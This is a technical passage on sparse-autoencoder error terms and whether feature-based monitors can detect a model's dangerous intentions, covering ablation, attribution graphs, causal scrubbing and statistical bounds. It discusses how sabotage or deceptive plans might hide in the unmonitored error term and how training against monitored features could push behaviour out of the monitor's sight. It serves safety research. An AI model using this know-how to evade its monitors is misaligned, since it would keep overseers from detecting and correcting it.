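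Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but argued that the random points were the wrong comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, while Gurnee's noise was spread equally across all directions, so much of it went into directions the model barely uses. An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline moved each activation towards another one, but this partly subtracts the original activation, which is damaging in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones, and moved the activation the same distance along that difference. Against these baselines, the dictionary errors were no longer unusually harmful on average, although the comparison still varied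 considerably by layer.

A safety case cannot rely on this result. The new baseline uses changes that match the size and shape of real differences between texts, so an error that does as much damage as the baseline affects the model as much as a real change of content would. The correction removes the evidence that dictionary errors are unusually harmful, but the errors still have a substantial effect. Engels and colleagues also found that the error matters. When they added either half of it back to the reconstruction, the model recovered its lost predictive performance roughly in proportion to the size of that half. All of these figures are averages over ordinary text, so a large effect on a few rare inputs would barely change them.

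Massive activations make both the size of the error and these baselines harder to interpret. Delisle and Tan found that 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer lies along one direction. If Lee and Heimersheim's covariance included the few token positions responsible for this, most of their covariance-matched noise would point along a direction that dictionaries reconstruct almost perfectly, while the dictionary's own errors point elsewhere. This should affect the baseline made from pairs of real activations less, because few pairs include such a position. That baseline gave similar results.

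Massive activations hide the error, but they don't seem to cause most of it. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, standard dictionaries with 64 active features left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training cut this leftover by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, the worst case, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Gemma 2 9B had the weakest dominant direction of their ten models, so that direction probably had little effect on the split that Engels and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 9B.

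### Why rare concepts go missing

The absent features are not a random sample. Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had their own feature in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. The model explained what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million features.

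Differences in how often concepts occur explained most of the gaps. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features (those that activated at least once on a large sample). The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was about one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features to have the same chance. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the training data has to grow in proportion.

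Developers can now train larger dictionaries than these 2024 ones, but the features of high concern in Grosse's sketch are almost never active in legitimate use. Text about deception is common in novels and news reports, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained features for deception and power-seeking. However, Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A dictionary trained on web text learns from a model's states while it processes other people's writing, not while it plans its own sabotage.

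Training on deployment logs would be of limited help. Suppose each session has 10,000 tokens, a model sabotages one session in 100,000, and the feature for its plan is active on 100 tokens of that session. The feature is then active on one token in ten million overall, which is close to the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. If the model sabotaged one session in ten million, the feature would be active on one token in a billion.

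A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A plan to sabotage code might likewise appear as a combination of features, which again raises the problem of recognising dangerous combinations.

### Refusal as a test case

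Most of the direct evidence about safety-relevant content concerns refusal, probably because researchers can make a chat model refuse on demand. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim research report, studied a single direction in activation space that strongly influences whether Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat refuses a request. It found that dictionaries trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few features. The closest feature was coarse, and steering with it worked less well than steering with the direction itself. Either the dictionary lacked the concept, or it had split it across many features.

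In the same report, dictionaries trained on chat data did better. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on activations of the same chat model, so the difference came from the text. A developer can fix this gap because chat logs contain many refusals, but there is no comparable collection of a deployed model's real attempts at sabotage.

Readable features account for at least part of refusal, so it is not confined to the error term. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified features that causally influence refusal in two open chat models. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, also found that refusal depends partly on readable features, with some redundancy among them. However, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that after researchers suppressed a behaviour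 by holding features fixed, it could return, mostly through the error term.

So features can be real causes of a behaviour without being its only cause. This matters less for a monitor, because a feature can still reveal the behaviour when part of the effect passes through the error. It is a more serious problem for a developer who claims that suppressing the features makes the behaviour impossible. It is unclear how far this carries over from refusal to deception. Refusal is frequent, and developers train it in deliberately. A model's private intention to mislead would be neither frequent nor deliberately trained, so it would be more likely to be in the error term and harder to study.

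### Artefact or computation?

One reading of the evidence so far is that the error term is mainly an artefact of the dictionary, and some theory supports it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Jingyi Cui, Qi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives what a sparse autoencoder learns when every activation is a sum of features that share dimensions. The autoencoder generally fails to recover these features unless they are extremely sparse. Features that overlap with many others come out too small, and some vanish entirely. An error term would therefore exist even if the model contained only features.

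Limiting how many features can be active at once can also make a dictionary learn the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with known features and trained dictionaries that could activate fewer features than were really present. These dictionaries had a lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary under the same limit, because they mixed several true features into one direction. Someone who compared dictionaries for a language model by reconstruction error, as is usual, might therefore reject the correct one. A small error is poor evidence that the features are right, and a larger error may only reflect that the dictionary keeps them separate.

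The argument that the error term contains real computation rests on the London boroughs, the refusal direction and the effect of the error on predictions. Claude 3 Sonnet clearly has information about boroughs that have no feature. Restoring either half of the error in Gemma 2 9B improves its predictions, which noise would not do. Templeton and colleagues also describe their own set of features as incomplete.

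The two readings are more compatible than they seem, and the label "artefact" can be misleading. Vanishing features count as an artefact because they vanish as a result of how dictionaries work, but what ends up in the error term is a real feature that the model may be using. Introduced error can also hide a feature. In the worked example, a feature that extends 2 units along its direction falls below the encoder's threshold of 2.2, so the monitor reads zero while the later layers receive 2.

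For a monitor, the useful distinction is whether the error term adds anything to what the features already reveal. Let $D$ be the event that the model is about to do something dangerous, and $x$ the full list of feature activations. The monitor loses nothing by ignoring the error term if

$$P(D \mid x, e) = P(D \mid x)$$

on every activation that occurs in use. This could hold even for a large error with a large effect, if it only repeated what the features show. It could fail for a tiny one. None of the decompositions above measures it. A researcher could get closer by training one classifier on the features and another on the whole activation and comparing how well they detect the danger, much as Google DeepMind has done with probes for harmful intent. The comparison needs examples of $D$, though, and for sabotage those have to come from model organisms or role-play.

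### Could training move computation into the error term?

The models in these experiments were trained without reference to a dictionary, so the contents of their error terms come from how the dictionaries were made. That might change when a developer relies on a dictionary. If training rewards a model for keeping the worrying features inactive, the model can earn the same reward by dropping the bad behaviour or by representing it in a way that those features don't register. This is why Anthropic, in its post on sleeper agents, advises developers not to train against the features they plan to monitor.

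Weaker forms of the pressure are harder to avoid. A developer who trains several candidate models and releases one that sets off no alarms is selecting for features that don't trigger them, whether or not the behaviour is gone. This pressure is slight, because picking one candidate out of eight provides at most three bits of information, while gradient training gives feedback on every example. But it builds up if the developer keeps adjusting the training recipe until the alarms stop. Ordinary fine-tuning can also enlarge the error term without any such pressure, because a dictionary made beforehand has no entries for anything new the model learns.

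There is little direct evidence that training moves behaviour into a dictionary's error term. Suppressed behaviour can return through the error term, but this finding comes from models that nobody had trained to use it, so it shows only what the error term can carry. The stable nonlinear error in Gemma 2 9B suggests that even very large dictionaries will leave unexplained variance that training could use. Neither result shows how readily training would move a behaviour there, or whether that would be easier than removing the behaviour.

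A controlled experiment could address this by training two copies of a model organism, penalising the monitored features in only one, and comparing how much of the remaining misbehaviour in each depends on the error term of the original dictionary. Researchers would then train a new dictionary on the penalised copy. If the misbehaviour shows up in readable features again, the developer can deal with the problem by retraining the dictionary after each round of training and keeping the new one out of the reward. If it stays in the error term, a new dictionary won't protect against it, and the developer would need a monitor that reads the whole activation.

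## How is the causal effect of the error term measured?

Researchers measure how much a behaviour depends on the error term by changing the term inside a running model and recording what happens to the output. They need this measurement to tell whether training has moved the behaviour into the error term. The size of the error is a poor guide, because a small error may affect later layers more than a large one does.

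### Removing the error term or swapping it

Every test needs a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues use the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other. For a harmful request, $m$ could be the log probability of an opening such as "Sure" minus that of one such as "Sorry".

An ablation of the error term goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the chosen layer, and use the dictionary to split the activation into $\hat a$ and $e$.
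2. Choose a replacement $e'$, which can be zero, the average error over a reference set, or the error from another input.
3. Put $\hat a + e'$ in place of the activation and let the later layers run.
4. Compare $m$ with its value in the unmodified run.

The prompt, the earlier layers and the features at the chosen layer stay the same. Everything computed afterwards can change, including the features and error terms from other dictionaries at later layers. The test therefore measures the total effect of replacing this one error, through every path to the output.

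Zeroing removes everything in the error term at once, so it doesn't show what the model was using the error for. Patching between two prompts that differ in one respect is more specific. Marks and colleagues use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and patch a value from the second prompt's run into the first's. The resulting change in $m$ is the indirect effect of that value. For the error term it is

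$$\text{IE}(m; e) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value by force. If copying only the error moves the model from "is" towards "are", the error term contains information about grammatical number, and later layers use it. The features keep their values for "The teacher", and so does anything in the error term that the two prompts share. In a safety test, the two prompts might differ only in whether they mention that people will review the transcript.

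### Estimating the effect from gradients

There is an error term at every layer and token position, and an exact test of each one needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. It takes the gradient of $m$, which gives the slope of $m$ in every direction at the current activation, and multiplies it by the proposed change:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_e m \cdot (e_{\text{patch}} - e)$$

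Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every feature and error term in the model. The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from $e$ to $e_{\text{patch}}$, an assumption that fails if there is a threshold between them.

In the worked example, the activation is $a = (4, 6, 1)$, and the neuron $m = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_3 - 2)$ starts some dangerous behaviour when $a_1 - a_3$ is above 2. The true activation gives a difference of 3, so $m = 1$. Without the error term $e$, the difference is 1 and $m = 0$, so the real effect of removing $e$ is −1. Attribution patching estimates −2, because the slope at the true activation is 1 and removing $e$ lowers the difference by 2. Attribution patching can also start from the reconstruction and estimate the effect of adding $e$. The neuron is off there, so the slope and the estimate are both zero, but the real effect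 is +1. This second mistake is more worrying for safety, because a mechanism that is inactive on the test prompt can look irrelevant even if a small change would activate it.

Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope at several points along the way:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_e m \Big|_{e_k}\right) \cdot (e_{\text{patch}} - e)$$

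Here the $e_k$ are evenly spaced between $e$ and $e_{\text{patch}}$. In the example, the slope is 1 on half the path and 0 on the rest, so the estimate is about −1 in one direction and +1 in the other. Marks and colleagues use ten points. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

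These methods measure the effect of one part at a time. To test a whole explanation, researchers group the parts with large effects into a circuit $C$. They can then remove everything outside $C$ and check whether the behaviour remains, or remove $C$ and check whether the behaviour stops.

Let $m(C)$ be the average of $m$ when the researchers mean-ablate everything outside $C$. Let $m(M)$ be the average for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ the average when they ablate everything. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

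$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

and they measure circuit completeness as the faithfulness of everything that is not in the circuit:

$$F(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 100%, and the model without it produces 0% of the behaviour. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. If the model still scores 1 without the circuit, something outside the circuit can produce a quarter of the behaviour.

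Faithfulness and completeness scores depend on whether the error terms are counted as part of the circuit. A circuit that includes them may be very faithful even though nobody can interpret a large part of it. A safety argument therefore needs the faithfulness of the features without the error terms, and a completeness test that removes the features but leaves the error terms in place.

Marks and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance. When the circuit could include error nodes, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on four kinds of agreement sentence, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Some circuits were less faithful than the average. An 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative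 clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

When they then removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model performed much worse, and adding more features did not restore its performance. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This is expected because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while an MLP output is a single layer's addition to it.

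The completeness results were more encouraging, because ablating a few nodes of the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task even when Marks and colleagues left all the error terms in place. On these prompts, the error terms were necessary for full performance but could not produce the behaviour without the features, so a monitor tracking the right features would have detected the behaviour every time.

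Another of their experiments supports this. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time. A person then judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant to profession. Zeroing those 55 cut the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining on the same biased biographies lowered it further, to 52.0%, although gender alone was enough to get every training answer right. If the error terms had held an easily usable copy of the gender signal, the classifier would probably have learned to use it during retraining. However, gender is common and conspicuous in text, and the features might not capture a rare intention as well.

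### What an average can hide

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, repeated the relative-clause test on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. After a prompt such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should prefer "go" to "goes". The team also found that removing the residual stream errors did far more damage than removing the other errors.

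They then looked at how faithfulness varied between prompts for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes. Many scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1, mostly on prompts where the model had no strong preference between the two verbs. If the full model scores 0.5 on a prompt, the fully ablated model 0.4 and the circuit 0.9, the faithfulness is $(0.9 - 0.4)/(0.5 - 0.4) = 5$, and a few such prompts can dominate an average.

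The team dropped every prompt on which the full model scored 4 or lower, which left 16,433 of 50,538. Mean faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The remaining scores had two peaks, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Few prompts scored near the mean, so a developer could not use 0.526 to claim that the circuit explains about half of the behaviour on a typical prompt.

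This doesn't overturn the results for Pythia, because the team selected its nodes by attribution patching instead of integrated gradients and averaged a separate ratio for each prompt. Marks and colleagues average $m$ over the prompts before they divide, which protects against tiny denominators. But averaging first hides the two peaks, because a circuit that works perfectly on half the prompts and fails on the rest gets the same score as one that works half as well on all of them.

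The researchers guessed that the error terms held intermediate steps in the computation of a later feature for "plural subject". To test this, they mean-ablated the residual stream errors at the last token in all but the last two layers, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated but set selected features back to their original values. Restoring only the "plural subject" feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.8.

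This result, if it holds up, suggests that much of what starts in the error terms later passes through readable features, where a monitor could detect it. The team points out that it doesn't rule out a parallel route that bypasses those features. Restoring the features supplies the correct answer through them, whether or not the model also had another route.

One commenter raised a different objection, based on the finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the activation predicts only about half of the error. If the restored behaviour depended only on the other, nonlinear half, the error terms might contain no information about the sentence and merely keep the activation in the range that later layers normally receive. Without the error terms, those layers would receive inputs outside that range and fail to compute the features.

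One of the study's authors found this plausible but replied that patching in the error terms from the other prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form. A vector that only kept activations in their normal range would not do this. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection but thought both effects might be present. The obvious way to settle it would be to repeat the experiment with the two halves of the error separated, but nobody in the exchange had done so.

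### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The experiments above run the model repeatedly with something changed, whereas the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues describe a single run, in which transcoders replace the MLPs and the error terms stay fixed. Because the method also freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each activation, the input to every feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error nodes. An error node's contribution is the part of its vector that reaches the target feature and points in the direction that feature responds to.

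The graph shows how much a feature depends on unexplained vectors, but not where those vectors came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that the graph's exact agreement with the original model depends partly on computation that the method assigned to error nodes.

Holding the error terms fixed also makes the graph less reliable when a researcher changes a feature. In the real model, a change at one layer alters the error terms at later layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the consequence for one pair of SAEs on an agreement task. Even when the researchers patched in the exact new activations of the later features, keeping the old error term led to a wrong prediction of the effect. The prediction was off by 0.17 logits on average over 9,600 interventions, with a median of 0.06, because the error term's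 own change would have cancelled part of the effect. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token.)

Ameisen and colleagues summarise how much a graph relies on error nodes with two scores. They take the absolute value of every contribution and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. With $A$ for the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

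$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and travels through features only. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs instead. If $u_v$ is the influence of node $v$ on the output and $\varepsilon_v$ is the share of its inputs that come from error nodes, then

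$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v u_v (1 - \varepsilon_v)}{\sum_v u_v}$$

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the same two definitions to smaller graphs, counting only the features that its method grouped under a label. This completeness score is unrelated to the circuit completeness of Marks and colleagues. Computing it doesn't involve removing the circuit, and a high value is good.

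The completeness and replacement scores can be far apart. For example, suppose a chain has five steps from prompt to output, and each node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, because every node is 90% explained. The replacement score is only $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, because an error at any step breaks the path back to the prompt. The gap is wider for longer chains.

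In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues give as a representative example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The individual steps were about equally well explained, but 63% of the influence on the output started at error nodes with separate transcoders, compared with 39% with the cross-layer transcoder. This is probably partly because separate transcoders produce longer paths. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

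People usually read a pruned graph, and the nodes that pruning removes should also count as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes, the default, lowered completeness to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered completeness to 0.58.

Replacement scores describe contributions within the frozen model and ignore whether those contributions reinforce or cancel one another, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the behaviour would survive without the error nodes. The scores have some predictive value, since the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually ablating the first. They are most useful for identifying prompts that are badly explained.

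In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in garbled capitals for a macro that searches for passwords, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what activated the refusal features. The transcoders had presumably seen little text like this in training. Attackers often write unusual prompts, so the transcoders' good average score on ordinary text is weak evidence about the prompts that matter most for safety.

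### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test checks whether the right parts are in the circuit. It doesn't check whether researchers are right about what those parts represent, so a circuit whose features all have the wrong labels can get a perfect score. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which they describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

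The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about what information each part of the model carries, which implies that some internal values are interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, its values on any two even numbers should be interchangeable. The researcher then replaces values throughout the model with interchangeable ones from randomly chosen inputs, and compares the average loss before and after. If the loss rises a lot, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

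For a dictionary, the hypothesis might be that feature 1 represents French text and that the error term is irrelevant. The researcher would then replace feature 1's activation with its value on some other French text, and the error term with its value on any text. Both replacements happen in the same run, so the test covers the labels and the error term together. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, both inside and outside the circuit.

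Causal scrubbing has not become routine, partly because it takes so much computation. The model has exponentially many paths from input to output, and a full test resamples values separately for each. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls this impractical for even moderately complex hypotheses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that scrubbing can also pick out features that are merely correlated with the right ones.

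The test is also fairly lenient. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three formal tests. One reason is that it only makes replacements that should leave the output unchanged, and never checks whether replacements that should change the output do so. Under a hypothesis in which every value of the error term is unique, the test can't replace any of those values, so the hypothesis passes that part automatically. A developer therefore learns something about the error term only if the hypothesis includes the claim that the error term is irrelevant.

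### When the feature and the error term can each cause the behaviour

Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs whenever

$$f + e \ge 1$$

where $f$ is the activation of a monitored feature and $e$ is the strength of the same signal in the error term. For simplicity, each is either 0 or 1.

| $f$ | $e$ | Behaviour occurs? | After zeroing $e$ | After zeroing $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
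| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |

If both signals are present on every test prompt where the behaviour occurs, zeroing the error term changes nothing, so the feature has a faithfulness of 1 and the error term has a measured effect of zero. Resampling the error term also changes nothing, so the circuit passes causal scrubbing. But on a new prompt where $f = 0$ and $e = 1$, the behaviour occurs and the monitor doesn't detect it.

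The completeness test would have revealed this. Zeroing the feature while leaving the error term in place does not stop the behaviour, so the error term can cause it alone. But if $f$ is 1 on every test prompt, mean ablation leaves it unchanged, so the researcher has to set $f$ to zero or to its mean over a reference set that includes prompts where the feature is inactive.

Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning, so they could build circuits from them without a dictionary. Any redundancy they found was therefore in the model itself.

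After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", this model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%. Three MLP neurons reproduced 96.1% of that probability when all the others were set to zero. When Korznikov and colleagues instead zeroed only those three, 90.5% remained. The three neurons were therefore nearly sufficient for the prediction but largely unnecessary. A circuit of 20 neurons reached a faithfulness of 1.00, and removing it still left 62.5% of the probability.

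Korznikov and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and for 15 of them found a circuit of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95. For nine of these 15, removing the smallest circuit cut the probability to less than a fifth of its original value, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. For the other six, between 33% and 91% of the probability remained. They conclude that faithfulness saturates before completeness, and attribute the gap to redundant pathways for the same word. Their model is tiny, and the redundancy was between neurons, not between features and an error term. Still, a developer who reports only faithfulness could easily miss a second mechanism of this kind. Cui, Shen and Yang found that a suppressed behaviour can return through the error term, which suggests that dictionaries for larger models have the same problem.

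Even the completeness test needs at least one prompt on which the error term carries the signal. If $e = 0$ on every test prompt, zeroing the feature always stops the behaviour, so the test doesn't show that the error term could also cause it. A developer then has to argue from the number of prompts tested or search for the most harmful value the error term could take.

### Objections to ablation

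Some of an ablation's effect may come from the unusual state it creates rather than from losing the information in $e$. Resampling helps because the replacement is a real error vector, though it may not fit the features it now appears with. Controls also help. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that an effect supports a causal claim only if it exceeds that of matched controls, on data that the researchers did not use to choose what to ablate. For an error term, a matched control could be a change of the same size in another direction, as in the GPT-2 experiments with random points.

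The same paper recommends a continuous score over plain accuracy because accuracy cannot fall further once the model is failing. It also shows that details of the code matter. A naive and a corrected way of zeroing a single attention head gave almost unrelated rankings of the heads (a correlation of 0.057) and shared none of their top five.

The disturbance biases the two main tests in opposite directions. If zeroing the error term breaks the model, the error term looks more important than it is, which makes a safety argument too cautious. If removing the features breaks the model, the dangerous behaviour may stop because the model can no longer do anything complicated. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the error term can't cause the behaviour on its own. So a completeness test should also check that the model can still do unrelated tasks of similar difficulty.

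Effects can also cancel. If removing the error term raises $m$ by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average effect is zero. Effects can cancel within a single error vector too. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers split the error into two perpendicular parts and added them back in steps. Restoring more of one part improved the model's text predictions, while restoring more of the other made them worse. The whole error therefore had a smaller effect than its helpful part alone. A developer can easily handle cancellation between prompts by reporting the full distribution of effects, including the largest ones, instead of the mean. Cancellation within a vector is harder to handle because the researcher has to find a split that separates the two parts.

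Another problem is self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a model, later parts often change in a way that partly makes up for the loss, so the ablation understates what the part was contributing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four chat models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They shifted the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) to its value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict:

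$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they oppose the main signal, and they do so even in the unmodified model. Ablating the main neurons therefore removes this opposition along with the signal, rather than switching on a backup.

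Suppose the error term adds 4 to $m$, and a later component subtracts half of whatever the error term adds. Ablating the error term removes both contributions, so $m$ falls by only 2. That is the right number for a developer who wants to know whether a behaviour survives without the error term, but it understates how strong a signal the error term carries. The effect might be larger on another prompt, where the later component subtracts less.

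Ahmad and colleagues also argue that zero, mean and resampling ablation amount to different values of $\lambda$, and that for zero and mean ablation the value depends on the prompt. This may be one reason the methods often disagree. Their experiments concern individual neurons and attention heads, but a researcher could scale an error term up and down in steps in the same way, instead of only removing it.

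The last objection is that errors compound. A small error at one layer gives the next layer an unusual input, which that layer's dictionary reconstructs less well because it was trained on normal activations. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ReSAE* by replacing the activations at four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions. With standard SAEs, the model's loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the layers, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell, on average, to between about a fifth and a tenth of its normal value.

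They also trained a new kind of SAE that ignores whatever a linear function can predict from an earlier layer. The loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 when each SAE received activations altered by the earlier replacements, but by only 0.03 to 0.06 when each received the original model's activations. The SAEs were the same in both cases, so nearly all of the increase came from errors compounding across replacements.

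Measuring the effect of each error term separately and adding up the results doesn't reliably give their combined effect. In the AI Safety Camp study, removing the errors from a short run of early layers left faithfulness at 0.8 or higher, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 together cut it to about 0.3. The sum can also be too high. In Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues found that replacing four layers at once with standard SAEs did less damage than the four separate effects added together.

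A claim about the whole model therefore needs a test that removes the error terms from all layers in the same run. With current dictionaries, such a test damages the model so badly that any behaviour requiring skill, such as hiding a flaw in code, might disappear whether or not it depended on the error terms.

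## How many tests turn a measured effect into a statistical bound?

Suppose a researcher removes a model's error terms on 3,000 prompts, and a dangerous behaviour changes on 12 of them, or 0.4%. Another 3,000 prompts would give a different figure, so 0.4% is only an estimate. A safety case needs a bound, such as "with 95% confidence, removing the error terms changes the behaviour on fewer than 3% of such prompts". To state one, the researcher has to specify which prompts the claim covers, how the test changes the model, and how often the method used to calculate the bound gives a false one.

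### Bounding an average

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general procedure for tests that intervene on a model. The researcher first declares an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which supplies the prompts, and an intervention distribution $\Pi$, which supplies the changes to the model. For the error term, $\mathcal{D}$ might be a random draw from a company's coding sessions, and $\Pi$ might replace each error with the error from another random session. Every test draws a prompt $X$ and an intervention $I$ and gives a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the behaviour changes and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to bound is the average score over all possible draws:

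$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

If $\hat\theta_n$ is the average over $n$ independent tests, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 3,000 tests and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the right-hand side is 0.025. Added to the estimate of 0.004, it gives the bound of about 3%. For a half-width of $\varepsilon$, the researcher needs

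$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes $\ln 40 / 0.0002$, or about 18,400 tests. Halving the width takes four times as many, but raising the confidence to 99.9% only roughly doubles the number, to about 38,000. A researcher who tries 1,000 circuits and reports the best one can divide $\delta$ by 1,000 to allow for circuits that score well by chance. At 95% confidence, this raises the number of tests per circuit only to about 53,000.

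### Checking the results early

Hoeffding's interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop when they like the results. Each check is another chance for the estimate to be far off by luck, so the overall chance of error rises above 5%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain $\theta$ at the same time with probability at least $1-\delta$. The simplest version splits the allowed error between all the looks. It gives the $n$-th look a share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ and puts $\delta_n$ into Hoeffding's formula. These shares add up to $\delta$, so the researcher can stop at any time, for any reason. The price is a wider interval:

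| Half-width at 95% confidence | Tests if $n$ is fixed in advance | Tests if the researcher can stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 740 | 4,200 |
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 139,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 19 million |

Both columns assume that the scores might vary as much as their range allows. If nearly every test gives the same score, far fewer tests are enough. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get the saving from an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value $m$ of the mean. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and after $n$ tests has

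$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, fixed before test $t$. If the mean really is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the researcher can rule out any $m$ against which the gambler makes 20 times the starting money.

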